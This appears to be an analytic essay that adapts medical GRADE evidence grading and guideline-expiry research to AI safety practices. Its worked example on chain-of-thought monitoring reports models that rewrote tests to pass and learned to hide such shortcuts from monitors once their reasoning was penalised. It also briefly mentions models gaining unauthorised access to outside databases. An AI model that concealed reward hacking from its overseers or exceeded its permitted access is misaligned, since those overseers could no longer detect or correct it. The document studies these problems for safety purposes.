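| Risk of bias | The developer tested its own work and could influence the result | Clinicians may have known which responses came from OpenAI's new model |
| Inconsistency | Results differ across models and nobody knows why | Giving reasons for rules reduced misbehaviour in one experiment but not in another |
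| Indirectness | Researchers studied older models, simulated users or a surrogate outcome | Refusal rates stand in for attacks prevented |
| Imprecision | The study had few people, prompts or training runs | Only nine of 153 novices completed the core laboratory tasks |
| Publication bias | Developers may not publish tests and safeguards that failed | Companies rarely report safeguards they tried and abandoned |

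A developer's involvement shouldn't automatically lower the grade by a level. Schünemann and colleagues tell raters to lower a grade for bias only when they are confident that most of the evidence carries a substantial risk of it. The developer's hopes can affect the results if its staff decide which answers are "harmful", but can hardly do so if software counts how many programs run correctly.

A training experiment can provide less evidence than its number of test questions suggests. Suppose researchers train one model with a rule and another without it, then ask each model 10,000 questions. This measures those two models precisely, but training involves chance, and two models trained in the same way can turn out differently. So as evidence about the rule, the experiment is close to a trial with one patient in each group.

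Schünemann and colleagues lower the grade by one level if a surrogate outcome is close to the outcome that matters, as bone density is to fractures, and by two if it is distant, as calcium metabolism is to heart attacks. By that standard, evidence might drop one level if the outcome is a user's call to a crisis line, and two if it is a clinician's rating of the chatbot's text.

They also normally take two levels off animal studies. Studies in which a language model plays a suicidal user probably deserve a similar downgrade. However, laboratory work can be high-quality evidence when the question is about what happens in the laboratory. For example, tests showing that bacteria resist an antibiotic are a good reason to start with a different one. Similarly, a test on a model is direct evidence about that model, and becomes indirect only when somebody uses it to predict what people will do or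 how a different model will behave.

One of GRADE's reasons for raising a grade is that larger doses produce larger effects. AI developers could make good use of this criterion, because they can easily test a safeguard at several strengths and see whether its effect increases with strength.

### A full example: not penalising a model's reasoning

Most leading models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of planned misbehaviour. For example, a model asked to repair a program might write that it will alter the tests instead, so that the broken program passes. If a developer penalised the model during training for writing such things, the model might stop cheating, or it might learn to cheat without writing about it. OpenAI and Google avoid penalising what a model writes in its reasoning because of this second possibility.

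In 2025, OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks with and without a penalty for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. With the penalty, the model learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning but still cheated often. OpenAI has since had a policy against scoring a model's reasoning during training.

In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues gave a milder recommendation in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They thought the ability to monitor reasoning might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. That recommendation is expert opinion, although they could draw on OpenAI's experiment.

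Google later tested the rule by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more results from Google's safety report. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. The 61% fall was in the frequency of words associated with shortcuts, while features of the finished solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the shortcut-related words stayed about as frequent throughout.

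We can roughly calculate the penalty's effect from these figures. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in some period at the start of training, and that shortcuts then rose by 26%, the same as suspicious solutions.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Shortcuts mentioned | 89 | 80 |

On these assumptions, the number of hidden shortcuts quadrupled, while the number the model disclosed fell by only a tenth. The model may have kept disclosing many of its shortcuts but written much less about each one. A developer who counted only suspicious words would have thought the penalty was a great success.

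The comparison run makes it likely that the penalty caused the fall in suspicious words. It is weaker evidence about hidden shortcuts, because Google's quoted results include no figure for them from that run. A model might conceal more shortcuts as training goes on even without a penalty.

OpenAI has had accidents too, with less worrying results. In May 2026, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that the software scoring several of the company's released models had had access to their reasoning. (CoT stands for chain of thought, and RL for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results.) OpenAI found "no clear reductions" in how well it could monitor the models, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

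The safety organisation Redwood Research commented on a draft and then published its own assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The review describes two main checks. OpenAI compared the scores that the software gave with and without access to the reasoning, and found no measurable difference. It also tracked a general measure of how easy the models were to monitor, which stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and again found no change.

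Redwood Research's reviewer said this removed about 80% of the extra concern that the accident had caused. The remaining concern is about rare behaviour. In another model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the software scored 1.5% of training episodes. Suppose the model mentioned a desire for power in one in 1,000 of those, and the software marked it down each time. It would then penalise only 15 episodes in a million. OpenAI's general measure would hardly change, but over a long enough training run the model might learn never to mention the desire. Outsiders can't tell how many episodes that would be, because OpenAI treats the scale of its training as commercially sensitive.

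With this evidence, the grading goes as follows.

| Step | Judgement | Certainty after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Question | In models that reason in writing, does leaving the reasoning unpenalised, rather than penalising signs of misbehaviour in it, reduce the misbehaviour that models don't mention? | Not yet rated |
| Starting level | OpenAI's 2025 experiment varied the penalty | High |
| Risk of bias | Both companies tested their own models, but neither had an obvious interest in finding that the penalty backfires | High |
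| Inconsistency | OpenAI's accidents had no clear effect, probably because the pressure on the reasoning was very weak | High |
| Indirectness | Shortcuts on training tasks stand in for serious misbehaviour, and the models were old or small | Moderate |
| Imprecision | There were few training runs, which is enough for a claim about the direction of the effect but not its size | Moderate |
| Publication bias | Possible, but with no sign that it favours this result | Moderate |

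The claim that a penalty on reasoning makes a model hide more of its misbehaviour gets a final grade of moderate. A claim that the penalty triples the share it hides would get a low grade at best, because that figure comes from a single small run.

Most of the grade depends on OpenAI's deliberate experiment. The evidence from Google's accident alone would start at low and lose a level for indirectness. A threefold increase might ordinarily raise the grade by a level, but not without a matching figure from the comparison run. The accident is still useful because it suggests that OpenAI's result also holds for another company's model.

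Indirectness could become a bigger problem. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how far they can control the reasoning they do write. Some ways of building and training models increase these abilities. OpenAI calls the two measures "imperfect proxies" but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. A model that controls its reasoning better might also learn more quickly to hide things. Cheng reports that Google's models generally have more of this control than OpenAI's.

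Publication bias is hard to judge because developers may not know about their own failures. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticised Anthropic for accidents that exposed the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for three models. The post also applauded OpenAI for seemingly avoiding the mistake. OpenAI then built an automated system to search its past training runs and found similar accidents.

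A panel could reasonably turn the moderate grade into a strong recommendation. Developers lose little by giving up a penalty that left the model taking at least as many shortcuts as before, and they keep a way of catching misbehaviour. The recommendation should cover only penalties, not all training that involves reasoning. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a method that rewards reasoning that is informative about what the model then does, without using a monitor. They applied it to three test models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them through training against a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three.

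Following the rule also would not guarantee that a model's reasoning is informative. Redwood Research's reviewer thought other causes, such as training new models on the output of older ones, might easily matter more than the small accidents at OpenAI.

### A shorter example: a safety lead for a team of agents

Developers sometimes have several copies of a model work as a team of agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole product. Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

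In one task, a team built a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The team had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the test set had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14. Keeping to the budget meant missing at least half of the cases. The researchers scored safety by the share of sepsis cases the program caught.

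The other task was to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many views but contain little misinformation. These goals also conflicted, because most of the popular articles were misinformation.

The researchers randomly assigned each run to a way of organising the work, with around 30 runs for each combination of model and arrangement. In one arrangement, one of the eight programmers was the safety lead and had authority to change anyone's code. In another, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The table shows how many percentage points safer the product was than an ordinary team's.

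| Arrangement | Sepsis, average of five models | Sepsis, lowest and highest model | News, average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | +24 | +1 to +60 | +12 |
| Group chat | +13 | −3 to +54 | +4 |
| Safety lead | +26 | −1 to +79 | +2 |
| Safety document | +15 | +5 to +54 | +5 |
| Safety lead and document | +32 | +11 to +84 | +9 |

The evidence for a safety lead starts at high because the study used random assignment. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the models, but they calculated the scores from known answers, so bias is not a serious worry. The grade drops one level for inconsistency because the lead made a huge difference to one model's work on sepsis and none to another's, and its average effect on the news task was too small to distinguish from zero. It drops another level for indirectness because the study used only Claude models and invented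 tasks with impossible targets, so the final grade is low.

Combining a lead with a document does better. Average safety improved in all five models on both tasks, but the gains ranged from 3.5 to 84 points. The evidence that the combination helps at all loses only one level, for indirectness, and is graded moderate.

Srinivasan and colleagues make a separate claim about why the lead helps. They had a language model read the agents' records for the sepsis task and look for agents that had tested the finished program on real data, noticed dangerous mistakes or tried to fix them. In the statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 76% of the lead's benefit. But the researchers did not assign the behaviours at random, so the evidence for this explanation would start at low.

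A grade can also support advice against relying on a practice. For example, having agents review one another's work did not reliably make the teams as safe as a single agent, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

### Provisional grades for current practices

The table shows the scheme's grades for eleven practices and two choices of values, most of them from earlier sections. Each grade applies only to the outcome listed beside it.

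| Practice | Outcome | Best evidence | Grade | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not penalising a model's written reasoning | Misbehaviour the model doesn't mention | OpenAI's 2025 experiment, supported by Google's accident | Moderate | Shortcuts stand in for serious misbehaviour |
| Safety lead and safety document in a team of agents | Safety of what the team builds | Srinivasan and colleagues' randomised runs | Moderate | Only Claude models, on invented tasks |
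| Classifiers that block weapons requests | Attacks that get past the model | Sharma and colleagues' comparison with and without classifiers | Moderate | The developer ran the test, with automated attacks |
| Safe partial answers instead of flat refusals | Helpfulness at similar safety | Yuan and colleagues' two versions of one model | Moderate | The developer ran the test |
| Filtering viral data out of an open-weight model's training | Protection after somebody retrains the model | Maiwald and colleagues' experiment on protein models | Moderate, that protection is weak | Predicting mutations stands in for dangerous ability |
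| Teaching a model the reasons for its rules | Misbehaviour | Kutasov and colleagues, and Khursheed and colleagues | Low | The experiments disagree |
| Refusing questions about biological weapons | What novices can do in a laboratory | Hong and colleagues' randomised trial | Very low | The trial did not vary refusals, and few people succeeded |
| Red teaming before release | Harmful failures after release | Microsoft's series of cases | Very low | No comparison with similar products that nobody red-teamed |
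| OpenAI's October 2025 changes for users in distress | Users' safety | Clinicians' ratings of responses | Very low | Nobody followed the users |
| Capability thresholds | Harm from released models | None | No evidence to grade | Support comes from expert opinion and common practice |
| Repeated reminders that a companion isn't human | Emotional dependence | None | No evidence to grade | Experts disagree about whether reminders help or harm |
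| Never producing sexual content involving minors | Not applicable | Not applicable | Ungraded (value) | Not applicable |
| Helping with a tobacco business plan without a lecture | Not applicable | Not applicable | Ungraded (value) | Not applicable |

No practice gets a high grade. The five practices graded moderate all rest on experiments in which researchers varied the practice and measured a model's output soon afterwards. Each lost one level, either for indirectness or for a combination of smaller doubts.

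The evidence on refusals comes from a randomised trial, so it starts at high, but it would fall to very low. Hong and colleagues' trial loses one level for imprecision because only nine people completed the core tasks. It loses two more for indirectness because it used models that developers have since replaced, and because it compared unguarded AI with no AI, which tests what a perfect refusal policy could achieve rather than what any real policy does.

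The evidence for OpenAI's changes for users in distress starts at a lower grade because the clinicians compared two different models. Their ratings are also a very indirect measure of safety, so the grade falls to very low. A very low grade doesn't mean the changes were a bad idea.

Red teaming's very low grade applies to the broad claim that red-teamed products cause less harm. The claim that a red team has found a particular security hole could get a high grade.

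The moderate grades would fall if the outcome were harm to people, because a model's output is only a surrogate for that harm. According to BMJ Best Practice, the overall grade for a practice is usually the lowest grade among the outcomes critical to the decision. A panel that counted harm to people as critical would probably give nearly every practice in the table an overall grade of low or very low.

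The two value choices have no grade because no measured effect would settle them. Values also affect the graded rows, through the choice of which outcome to measure. Safer answers to sepsis cases cost more money, and an experiment can't determine how much a hospital should pay to catch one more case.

### Would other graders agree?

Schünemann and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Mustafa and colleagues as evidence that people with suitable training rate evidence reliably using GRADE, but they do not give a rate of agreement. They still expect legitimate disagreements, and they see GRADE's great merit as making raters state their judgements openly rather than guaranteeing the same judgement every time.

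Schünemann and colleagues give an example of how two careful reviewers can differ. Suppose a body of evidence has slight problems with study quality, consistency and precision, none serious enough on its own to lower the rating by a level. One reviewer gives the studies the benefit of the doubt on each problem and rates the evidence high. Another decides that the problems together justify lowering the rating by one level, to moderate. Schünemann and colleagues ask raters to explain such borderline decisions in a footnote.

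The row on classifiers, which stopped most of the automated attacks that had worked without them, could easily divide graders in this way.

| Possible doubt | Lenient grader | Middle grader | Strict grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic designed both the safeguard and the test | Not serious, given such a large effect | A minor doubt | Lower one level |
| Automated attacks stand in for skilled human attackers | Not serious, since the attacks included unfamiliar kinds | A minor doubt | Lower one level |
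| Grade | High | Moderate, because the doubts add up to one level | Low |

All three positions are defensible. The table of practices uses the middle one, mainly because skilled people have beaten similar safeguards. A grader who knew more about how human attackers work might have good reason to choose another.

Graders of AI practices would probably agree less often than medical raters at first, because they have no shared training or stock of worked examples. A panel could measure agreement by having two people grade the same practices separately before discussing them, then correcting for chance. If each grader rated 70% of practices very low and 10% at each of the other three levels, they would agree on 52% of practices by chance alone. If they agreed on 80%, their agreement after correcting for chance would be only 0.58 out of a possible 1.

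## How often should a safety standard be revised?

A grade describes the evidence on the day a panel assigns it. The laboratory trial of novices was graded one level lower partly because developers had already replaced the models it used. Many other grades will fall for the same reason unless somebody repeats the work on newer models. Medical researchers have measured how quickly medical advice goes out of date, and their figures are a useful baseline for AI.

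### How fast medical advice ages

*Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* (2001) examined 17 guidelines that a US government agency still had in circulation. The researchers surveyed the original panel members and searched for newer studies. They found that seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, and three were still valid, but they could not decide about the last. They estimated that a tenth of such guidelines are outdated after 3.6 years and half after 5.8 years, and advised checking each guideline every three years.

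The systematic reviews that panels rely on stay current for about as long. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007) followed 100 of them until new research substantially changed a main result, revealed a harm or otherwise altered what a doctor should do. The median time was 5.5 years, but 23% of the reviews were out of date within two years, and 7% already were on the day they were published.

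Advice on a new disease goes out of date much faster. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) tracked 1,182 recommendations from NICE, the body that writes England's clinical guidelines. The median recommendation lasted 739 days, but the median for drug treatments was 335 days.

Among recommendations about COVID-19 treatments, those based on quantitative research lasted a median of 205 days, and those based on the committee's consensus lasted 354. In cardiology, by contrast, Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) found that advice with better evidence lasted longer. The results probably differ because researchers were running many trials of COVID-19 drugs at once, so new findings kept making the advice on drugs out of date, while few people were testing the advice based on consensus. An AI safety rule unchanged since 2023 may also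 have lasted only because nobody has tested it.

### A simple model of expiry

Suppose that half of a standard's findings expire in time *h*, its half-life, and that old findings are no more likely to expire in a given month than new ones. At a review after time *T*, the share that has expired is:

share expired = 1 − 2^(−*T*/*h*)

For a medical guideline with a half-life of 5.8 years that is reviewed after three years, *T*/*h* is 0.52 and the share expired is 30%. The table compares this with an AI standard that has an assumed half-life of six months.

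| Time since last review | Medical guideline (half-life 5.8 years) | AI standard (half-life 6 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1% | 11% |
| 3 months | 3% | 29% |
| 6 months | 6% | 50% |
| 1 year | 11% | 75% |
| 3 years | 30% | 98% |
| 5 years | 45% | 99.9% |

On these assumptions, an AI standard needs a review every three months to stay as current as a medical guideline reviewed every three years. Publishing also takes time, and NICE took an average of 29 days to publish an update after deciding on it. With a similar delay, 37% of the AI standard's findings would have expired by the time the new version came out.

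Nobody appears to have measured the half-life of AI safety findings. A particular model's refusal rate may hold for less than six months, while the advice to report scores on fresh questions should hold for decades. A researcher could get a first estimate by repeating 50 published experiments from 2024 on current models and counting how many results still hold.

The formula fits the medical data on systematic reviews closely, predicting that 22% expire within two years when 23% did. It fits guidelines less well, predicting that 35% are outdated after 3.6 years when the researchers estimated 10%, perhaps because a long guideline stays usable until several of its recommendations have failed. NICE's advice on COVID-19 expired at the predicted rate at first, then much faster. The formula predicts that three-quarters of it would expire in about four years, but this took only 781 days, probably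 because NICE withdrew many recommendations on running health services at around the same time. AI findings could also expire in batches, since replacing a model may make every finding about the old one obsolete on the same day.

### How a living guideline works

When guidance goes out of date quickly, one option is a living guideline, which a panel updates one recommendation at a time as important evidence appears. *What could health technology assessment learn from living clinical practice guidelines?* explains that the panel agrees in advance what will trigger an update and searches for new studies as often as the topic requires. Searches were daily for COVID-19 at the height of the pandemic and are every three months for stroke. The approach suits important, uncertain questions on which new evidence is likely to appear soon.

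The World Health Organization (WHO) revised its guideline on COVID-19 drugs as new evidence arrived. When the WHO judges that there is enough evidence about a drug, it asks a panel of clinicians, methods specialists and patients to consider the drug. The panel works from a continually updated analysis that combines the randomised trials. *Therapeutics for COVID-19*, by Agarwal, Agoritsas and colleagues, counts 14 versions of the guideline covering 15 treatments, and reports that new evidence changed the advice on eight of them.

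The guideline also changed for reasons other than new trials. Agarwal, Hunt and colleagues (2023), in *A living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19 (2020-2023)*, describe the fourteenth version, for which the panel set the smallest important reduction in the risk of hospitalisation at 1.5%, a judgement about what matters to patients. This judgement and new estimates of how likely patients were to need hospital care led the panel to sort people with milder illness into three risk groups and advise each separately. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* includes changed values among six situations that might call for an update. A standard for AI models would similarly need a way to reopen its value choices, for example when public opinion about what a chatbot should refuse has shifted.

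NICE's triggers for revising a guideline are easy to adapt to AI. They include a relevant new study, a change in policy or law, a safety warning about a drug, and data showing that the disease has changed. The AI equivalents would be a new experiment, a new law, a serious incident, and the release of a more capable model.

Living guidelines take a lot of work. Turner, Elliott and colleagues (2022), in *The Australian living guidelines for the clinical care of people with COVID-19*, studied a national taskforce that published an update every week. After five months, the taskforce had the equivalent of 11 full-time staff, seven panels and more than 200 contributors. It had screened 4,091 references and held 89 panel meetings to produce 66 recommendations, and some staff were still working until midnight. According to *Designing, refining and reflecting on 3 years of daily evidence surveillance*,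 the 74th version of the guidelines came out in May 2023 and the updates had stopped by August. Anyone who finds that version today could mistake it for current advice unless it carries a clear warning.

Users seem to like the approach. In *Is it possible to make 'living' guidelines?*, Wiles, Hibbert and colleagues (2024) found that 69% of surveyed users of Australia's living stroke guidelines trusted them more than the earlier fixed versions. But only about 1% of the mailing list responded, and enthusiasts were probably the most likely to respond. Over half of the developers who answered said the new process had increased their workload.

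### What the current rules require

Companies mostly schedule updates to their safety frameworks at regular intervals. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes the update clauses in force in December 2025 and the EU code's rule for reports on individual models.

| Document | Scheduled review | Event that prompts an update |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | At least yearly | None named in its review clause |
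| Google DeepMind's framework | At least yearly | Signs that the framework, or the company's adherence to it, is seriously undermined |
| Amazon's framework | At least yearly | Significant technological developments |
| Microsoft's framework | Discussion every six months | New developments, in general terms |
| G42's framework | Outside review every year | A model reaches a capability threshold |
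| EU code, reports on a company's most capable models | At least every six months | The case for accepting a model's risks is seriously undermined |

Anthropic's framework set no interval for revisions. It required the board to approve changes, and the company to publish them before they took effect. At the time, Anthropic's framework was on version 2.2 and Google DeepMind's was on version 3.0, while Meta's and Cohere's were still on their first versions.

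The specs that govern models' behaviour have looser rules for revision. OpenAI mostly updates its spec as problems and new products arise. Since the first version in 2024, it has added rules for AI agents and for users under 18. Anthropic expects to revise Claude's constitution as its understanding improves.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, and to publish a justification within 30 days if they make a material change. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, by default every three months. ISO, the international standards body, reviews its standards at least every five years. If an AI standard had a half-life of six months, the formula implies that almost none of it would still hold after five years. But ISO's main standard for managing AI mostly tells organisations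 what processes to have, and such advice goes out of date much more slowly than a test result.

California's law requires companies to disclose evidence for their risk practices but lets them revise the practices themselves. *Trust but Verify* describes this as a way to produce evidence for later policies, and says the law should not be treated as final. In the year after the law passed, AI models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, so risks that had been hypothetical were now documented. Even so, Singer and colleagues expect early decisions to shape California's approach for years, such as those on how detailed frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports.

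### When an event forces a review

*When Should Clinical Guidelines Be Updated?* (Shekelle, Eccles and colleagues, 2001) points out that a fixed review date can waste effort in a slow-moving field and come too late in a fast-moving one. OpenAI's experience in 2026 is an example of the second problem.

In August, after a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said its new safety measures were part of a wider tightening as models grow more capable, and not only a reaction to the breach. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, links the rewrite of OpenAI's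 framework to the new capability of a model called Astra, which had come close to the framework's "critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

The framework already called for a review at least once a year. Yet Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covers were still theoretical. A yearly review evidently doesn't guarantee a rewrite, since reviewers can decide each year that the old text is still adequate.

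If a standard is revised only in response to events, the event may be the harm the standard was meant to prevent. Events also don't mark gradual changes, such as a benchmark becoming too easy. A standard therefore needs both scheduled and event-triggered reviews, with the clock restarting after each. Some companies already combine the two to decide when to retest a model. Anthropic's 2025 framework called for a full assessment when a model had used about four times as much effective computing power as the last one assessed, or when six months of other improvements had accumulated.

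A trigger also has to be clear enough for people to agree when it has been met. Google DeepMind and the EU code both use the phrase "materially undermined", which people could easily interpret differently. OpenAI's new rule for its training runs is much more precise. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) explains that automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and that staff must pause the run if they can't confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring adds about a fifth to the computing cost of the work it covers.

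Anthropic told Axios that its own safeguards prevent the misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic has better safeguards or would need more evidence before pausing. If both companies published their triggers in the same form, the public could at least compare them.

### The cost of changing rules often

Frequent revision makes some rules less useful. A business that builds a product on OpenAI's models needs to know whose instruction will prevail when its own conflicts with a user's, and a new answer every quarter would be worse than a slightly imperfect permanent one. OpenAI acknowledges that training may lag behind changes to its spec, so a company that rewrote its rules every month and retrained every three would usually be running a model trained on old rules. Frequent changes also make it harder to gather better evidence, because a company comparing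 two crisis responses in a trial has to keep both fixed until the trial ends.

Many changes don't affect what a rule requires. NICE made 163 minor updates to its COVID-19 advice, mostly editorial ones such as clearer wording or new links. The recommendations that received these updates had been out for a median of only 100 days. Labelling such changes as minor would let auditors and businesses ignore them.

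A more serious worry is that regular revision gives a company regular opportunities to weaken its commitments. Loosening a rule can be reasonable. The AI company Magic says it may raise its capability thresholds if public evidence shows that more capable models pose no significant catastrophic risk, subject to board approval and outside advice. OpenAI's 2025 framework, by contrast, allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones, under conditions that included publicly acknowledging the change. But a rival's release is not evidence of whether a safeguard works, and if several companies had such a clause, one careless release could lower standards at all of them.

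A standard could guard against this by letting a company tighten a rule immediately but requiring it to publish its evidence and wait, perhaps for 60 days, before loosening one. California's requirement to justify changes is weaker because the justification can come after the change. The wait would also delay fixes to rules that make models refuse harmless requests.

### Expiry dates and automated review

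Much of the instability comes from revising a whole document at once. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* uses the example of a heart failure guideline with 37 recommendations to raise the question of how many must fail before the whole guideline needs updating. Giving each finding its own expiry date avoids that question. The dates below are guesses that a panel could correct as it learned how long findings last.

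| Finding | Expiry date | Event that would bring it forward |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers stop most automated attempts to get weapons information | 3 months | Somebody publishes an attack that works |
| A safety lead and safety document make teams of agents safer | 6 months | A new generation of models |
| Penalising a model's written reasoning makes it hide misbehaviour | 1 year | A new way of training models to reason |

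Separate review dates also save work. A panel that checked 40 findings every month would do 480 checks a year. If only ten of them went out of date quickly, it could check those monthly and the other 30 once a year, for a total of 150.

When a finding expires, the safeguard based on it should stay in place while the panel checks the evidence. Otherwise a company that disliked a safeguard could get rid of it by not paying for a new study.

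AI tools could speed up much of this checking. The Australian taskforce screened about 27 references a day, which a language model could do in minutes. It also held about four panel meetings a week, which are harder to automate because panels have to weigh harms, costs and values. One contributor said early on, "The limit is not tech, it's humans", but by August the team was increasingly frustrated by tasks it still had to do by hand.

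Evidence is often easier to update in AI safety than in medicine, because many AI safety experiments don't need patients. A developer could automatically rerun the comparison of classifiers on every new model, so that the grade would rest on a result only days old, though people would still need to check the scoring.

Experiments on people can't be repeated as quickly. Most of the AI models in the laboratory trial of novices were at least six months old when the results came out. If findings have a half-life of six months, at least half of the findings from such a trial would be out of date by the time it was published.

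## Would grading make safety standards better?

Grades and expiry dates take work to produce, so they are worthwhile only if they improve standards. A grade could show readers which rules have weak support and steer researchers towards important untested claims. It could also make a rule easier to drop, because nobody had presented it as certain. AI safety standards don't yet carry grades, so the evidence on whether grading works has to come from other fields.

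### Do grades expose weak support?

The WHO adopted GRADE in 2007. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence in effect estimates* (Alexander, Bero and colleagues, 2014) examined 43 WHO guidelines from the next few years. These contained 456 graded recommendations, of which 289 were strong. The WHO's own panels had rated the evidence low for 95 of the strong ones and very low for another 65. More than half therefore rested on evidence that, under GRADE, is normally too weak for a strong recommendation.

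GRADE allows exceptions, for example when a catastrophe is possible, so some of the 160 might have been justified. In a 2016 follow-up, Alexander's team judged whether each one was.

| Verdict on the strong recommendation | Number |
|---|---|
| It fits one of GRADE's accepted exceptions | 25 |
| The evidence deserved a moderate or high rating | 33 |
| It is a good practice statement and needed no grade | 29 |
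| It should have been conditional | 73 |
| Total | 160 |

These verdicts are themselves judgements, and Gordon Guyatt, one of GRADE's founders, was on the team that made them. But outsiders could check the WHO's panels only because the panels had published both ratings. The grades made weak support easy to see, but did much less to stop the panels from giving strong advice anyway.

AI has a rough equivalent in outside reviews of developers' risk reports. METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about the risks of using AI to do AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed people about their use of its model, but METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such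 surveys inaccurately. A GRADE panel would have called these problems imprecision and risk of bias.

The reviewers also assessed Anthropic's next report, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. A single grade for the whole report would have hidden the difference between these judgements, which could be shown by grading each claim separately, as GRADE does with outcomes.

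### Do grades steer research?

Cardiology is a discouraging precedent. Its guidelines have included evidence grades for decades, but the share of recommendations backed by the highest level of evidence has not risen. Software engineering is closer to AI because its researchers can often run experiments without patients.

*Evidence-Based Software Engineering* (Kitchenham, Dybå and Jørgensen, 2004) urged software engineers to copy medicine's approach to evidence. An engineer choosing a method would turn the choice into an answerable question, search for the best evidence, appraise it, combine it with experience and local circumstances, and later check how well the decision worked.

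Researchers responded by writing systematic reviews. Kitchenham and other colleagues found 20 published between January 2004 and June 2007, though eight described research trends and did not evaluate any technique. By the end of 2009 the total had reached 120. *Six years of systematic literature reviews in software engineering* (da Silva, Santos and colleagues, 2011) found that most of the newer reviews did not assess the quality of the studies they covered and offered no guidelines for practitioners.

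One review that did grade its evidence was *Empirical studies of agile software development* (Dybå and Dingsøyr, 2008). It covered 36 empirical studies of agile methods, in which teams build software in short cycles and keep revising their plans. Using GRADE, it rated the strength of the evidence on the methods' benefits and limitations as very low. It also pointed out that Scrum, a way of managing agile teams, had received far too little study for its popularity. A grade should give researchers this kind of direction. But companies didn't wait for the research, and agile methods became the usual way of building software.

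Programmers still seem to rely mostly on experience. Devanbu, Zimmermann and Bird (2016) surveyed 564 Microsoft programmers for *Belief & Evidence in Empirical Software Engineering*. The programmers held strong beliefs about what makes software better, and said these came mainly from personal experience and much less from research findings.

Software engineering had plenty of researchers willing to review evidence, but no body like the WHO had to turn their reviews into advice, and hardly anyone lost money or a licence for ignoring them. AI safety could easily end up in the same position. To avoid that, someone who funds research, or who can make a company do it, has to treat a low grade on an important practice as a reason to fund or require a test.

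Besides the grade, a funder needs to know how much a practice matters and how easily it can be tested. Capability thresholds and repeated reminders that an AI companion isn't human both have "no evidence to grade". A company could test the reminders on consenting adults within months, but nobody has a good design for testing thresholds. Thresholds matter more, but the next research grant might well do more good if it paid for a test of the reminders.

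### Do grades make a rule easier to drop?

For decades, office workers had to choose a new password every few months. The US Defense Department's *Password Management Guideline* of 1985 recommended a maximum lifetime of one year and supported it with a formula:

chance of a correct guess = (password's lifetime × guesses per unit of time) / number of possible passwords

An eight-letter password chosen at random has about 209 billion possibilities, so someone making 100 guesses a minute would have roughly a 1 in 4,000 chance of finding it in a year. Changing the password every 90 days would leave the chance of a break-in during the year about the same. The attacker would have only a 1 in 16,000 chance of finding each password, but the user would go through four of them.

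Changing passwords helps more against a very fast attacker, but the benefit is still limited. If the attacker could try every possible password in a year, a password that never changed would certainly be guessed. If the user instead chose a new random password every three months, the attacker could try a quarter of the possibilities before each change, so the chance of success would be 1 − (3/4)⁴, or 68%. However often the user changes the password, the chance never drops below about 63%. In *Quantifying the security advantage of password expiration policies*, Chiasson and van Oorschot (2015) concluded that the benefit of forced changes is minor at best.

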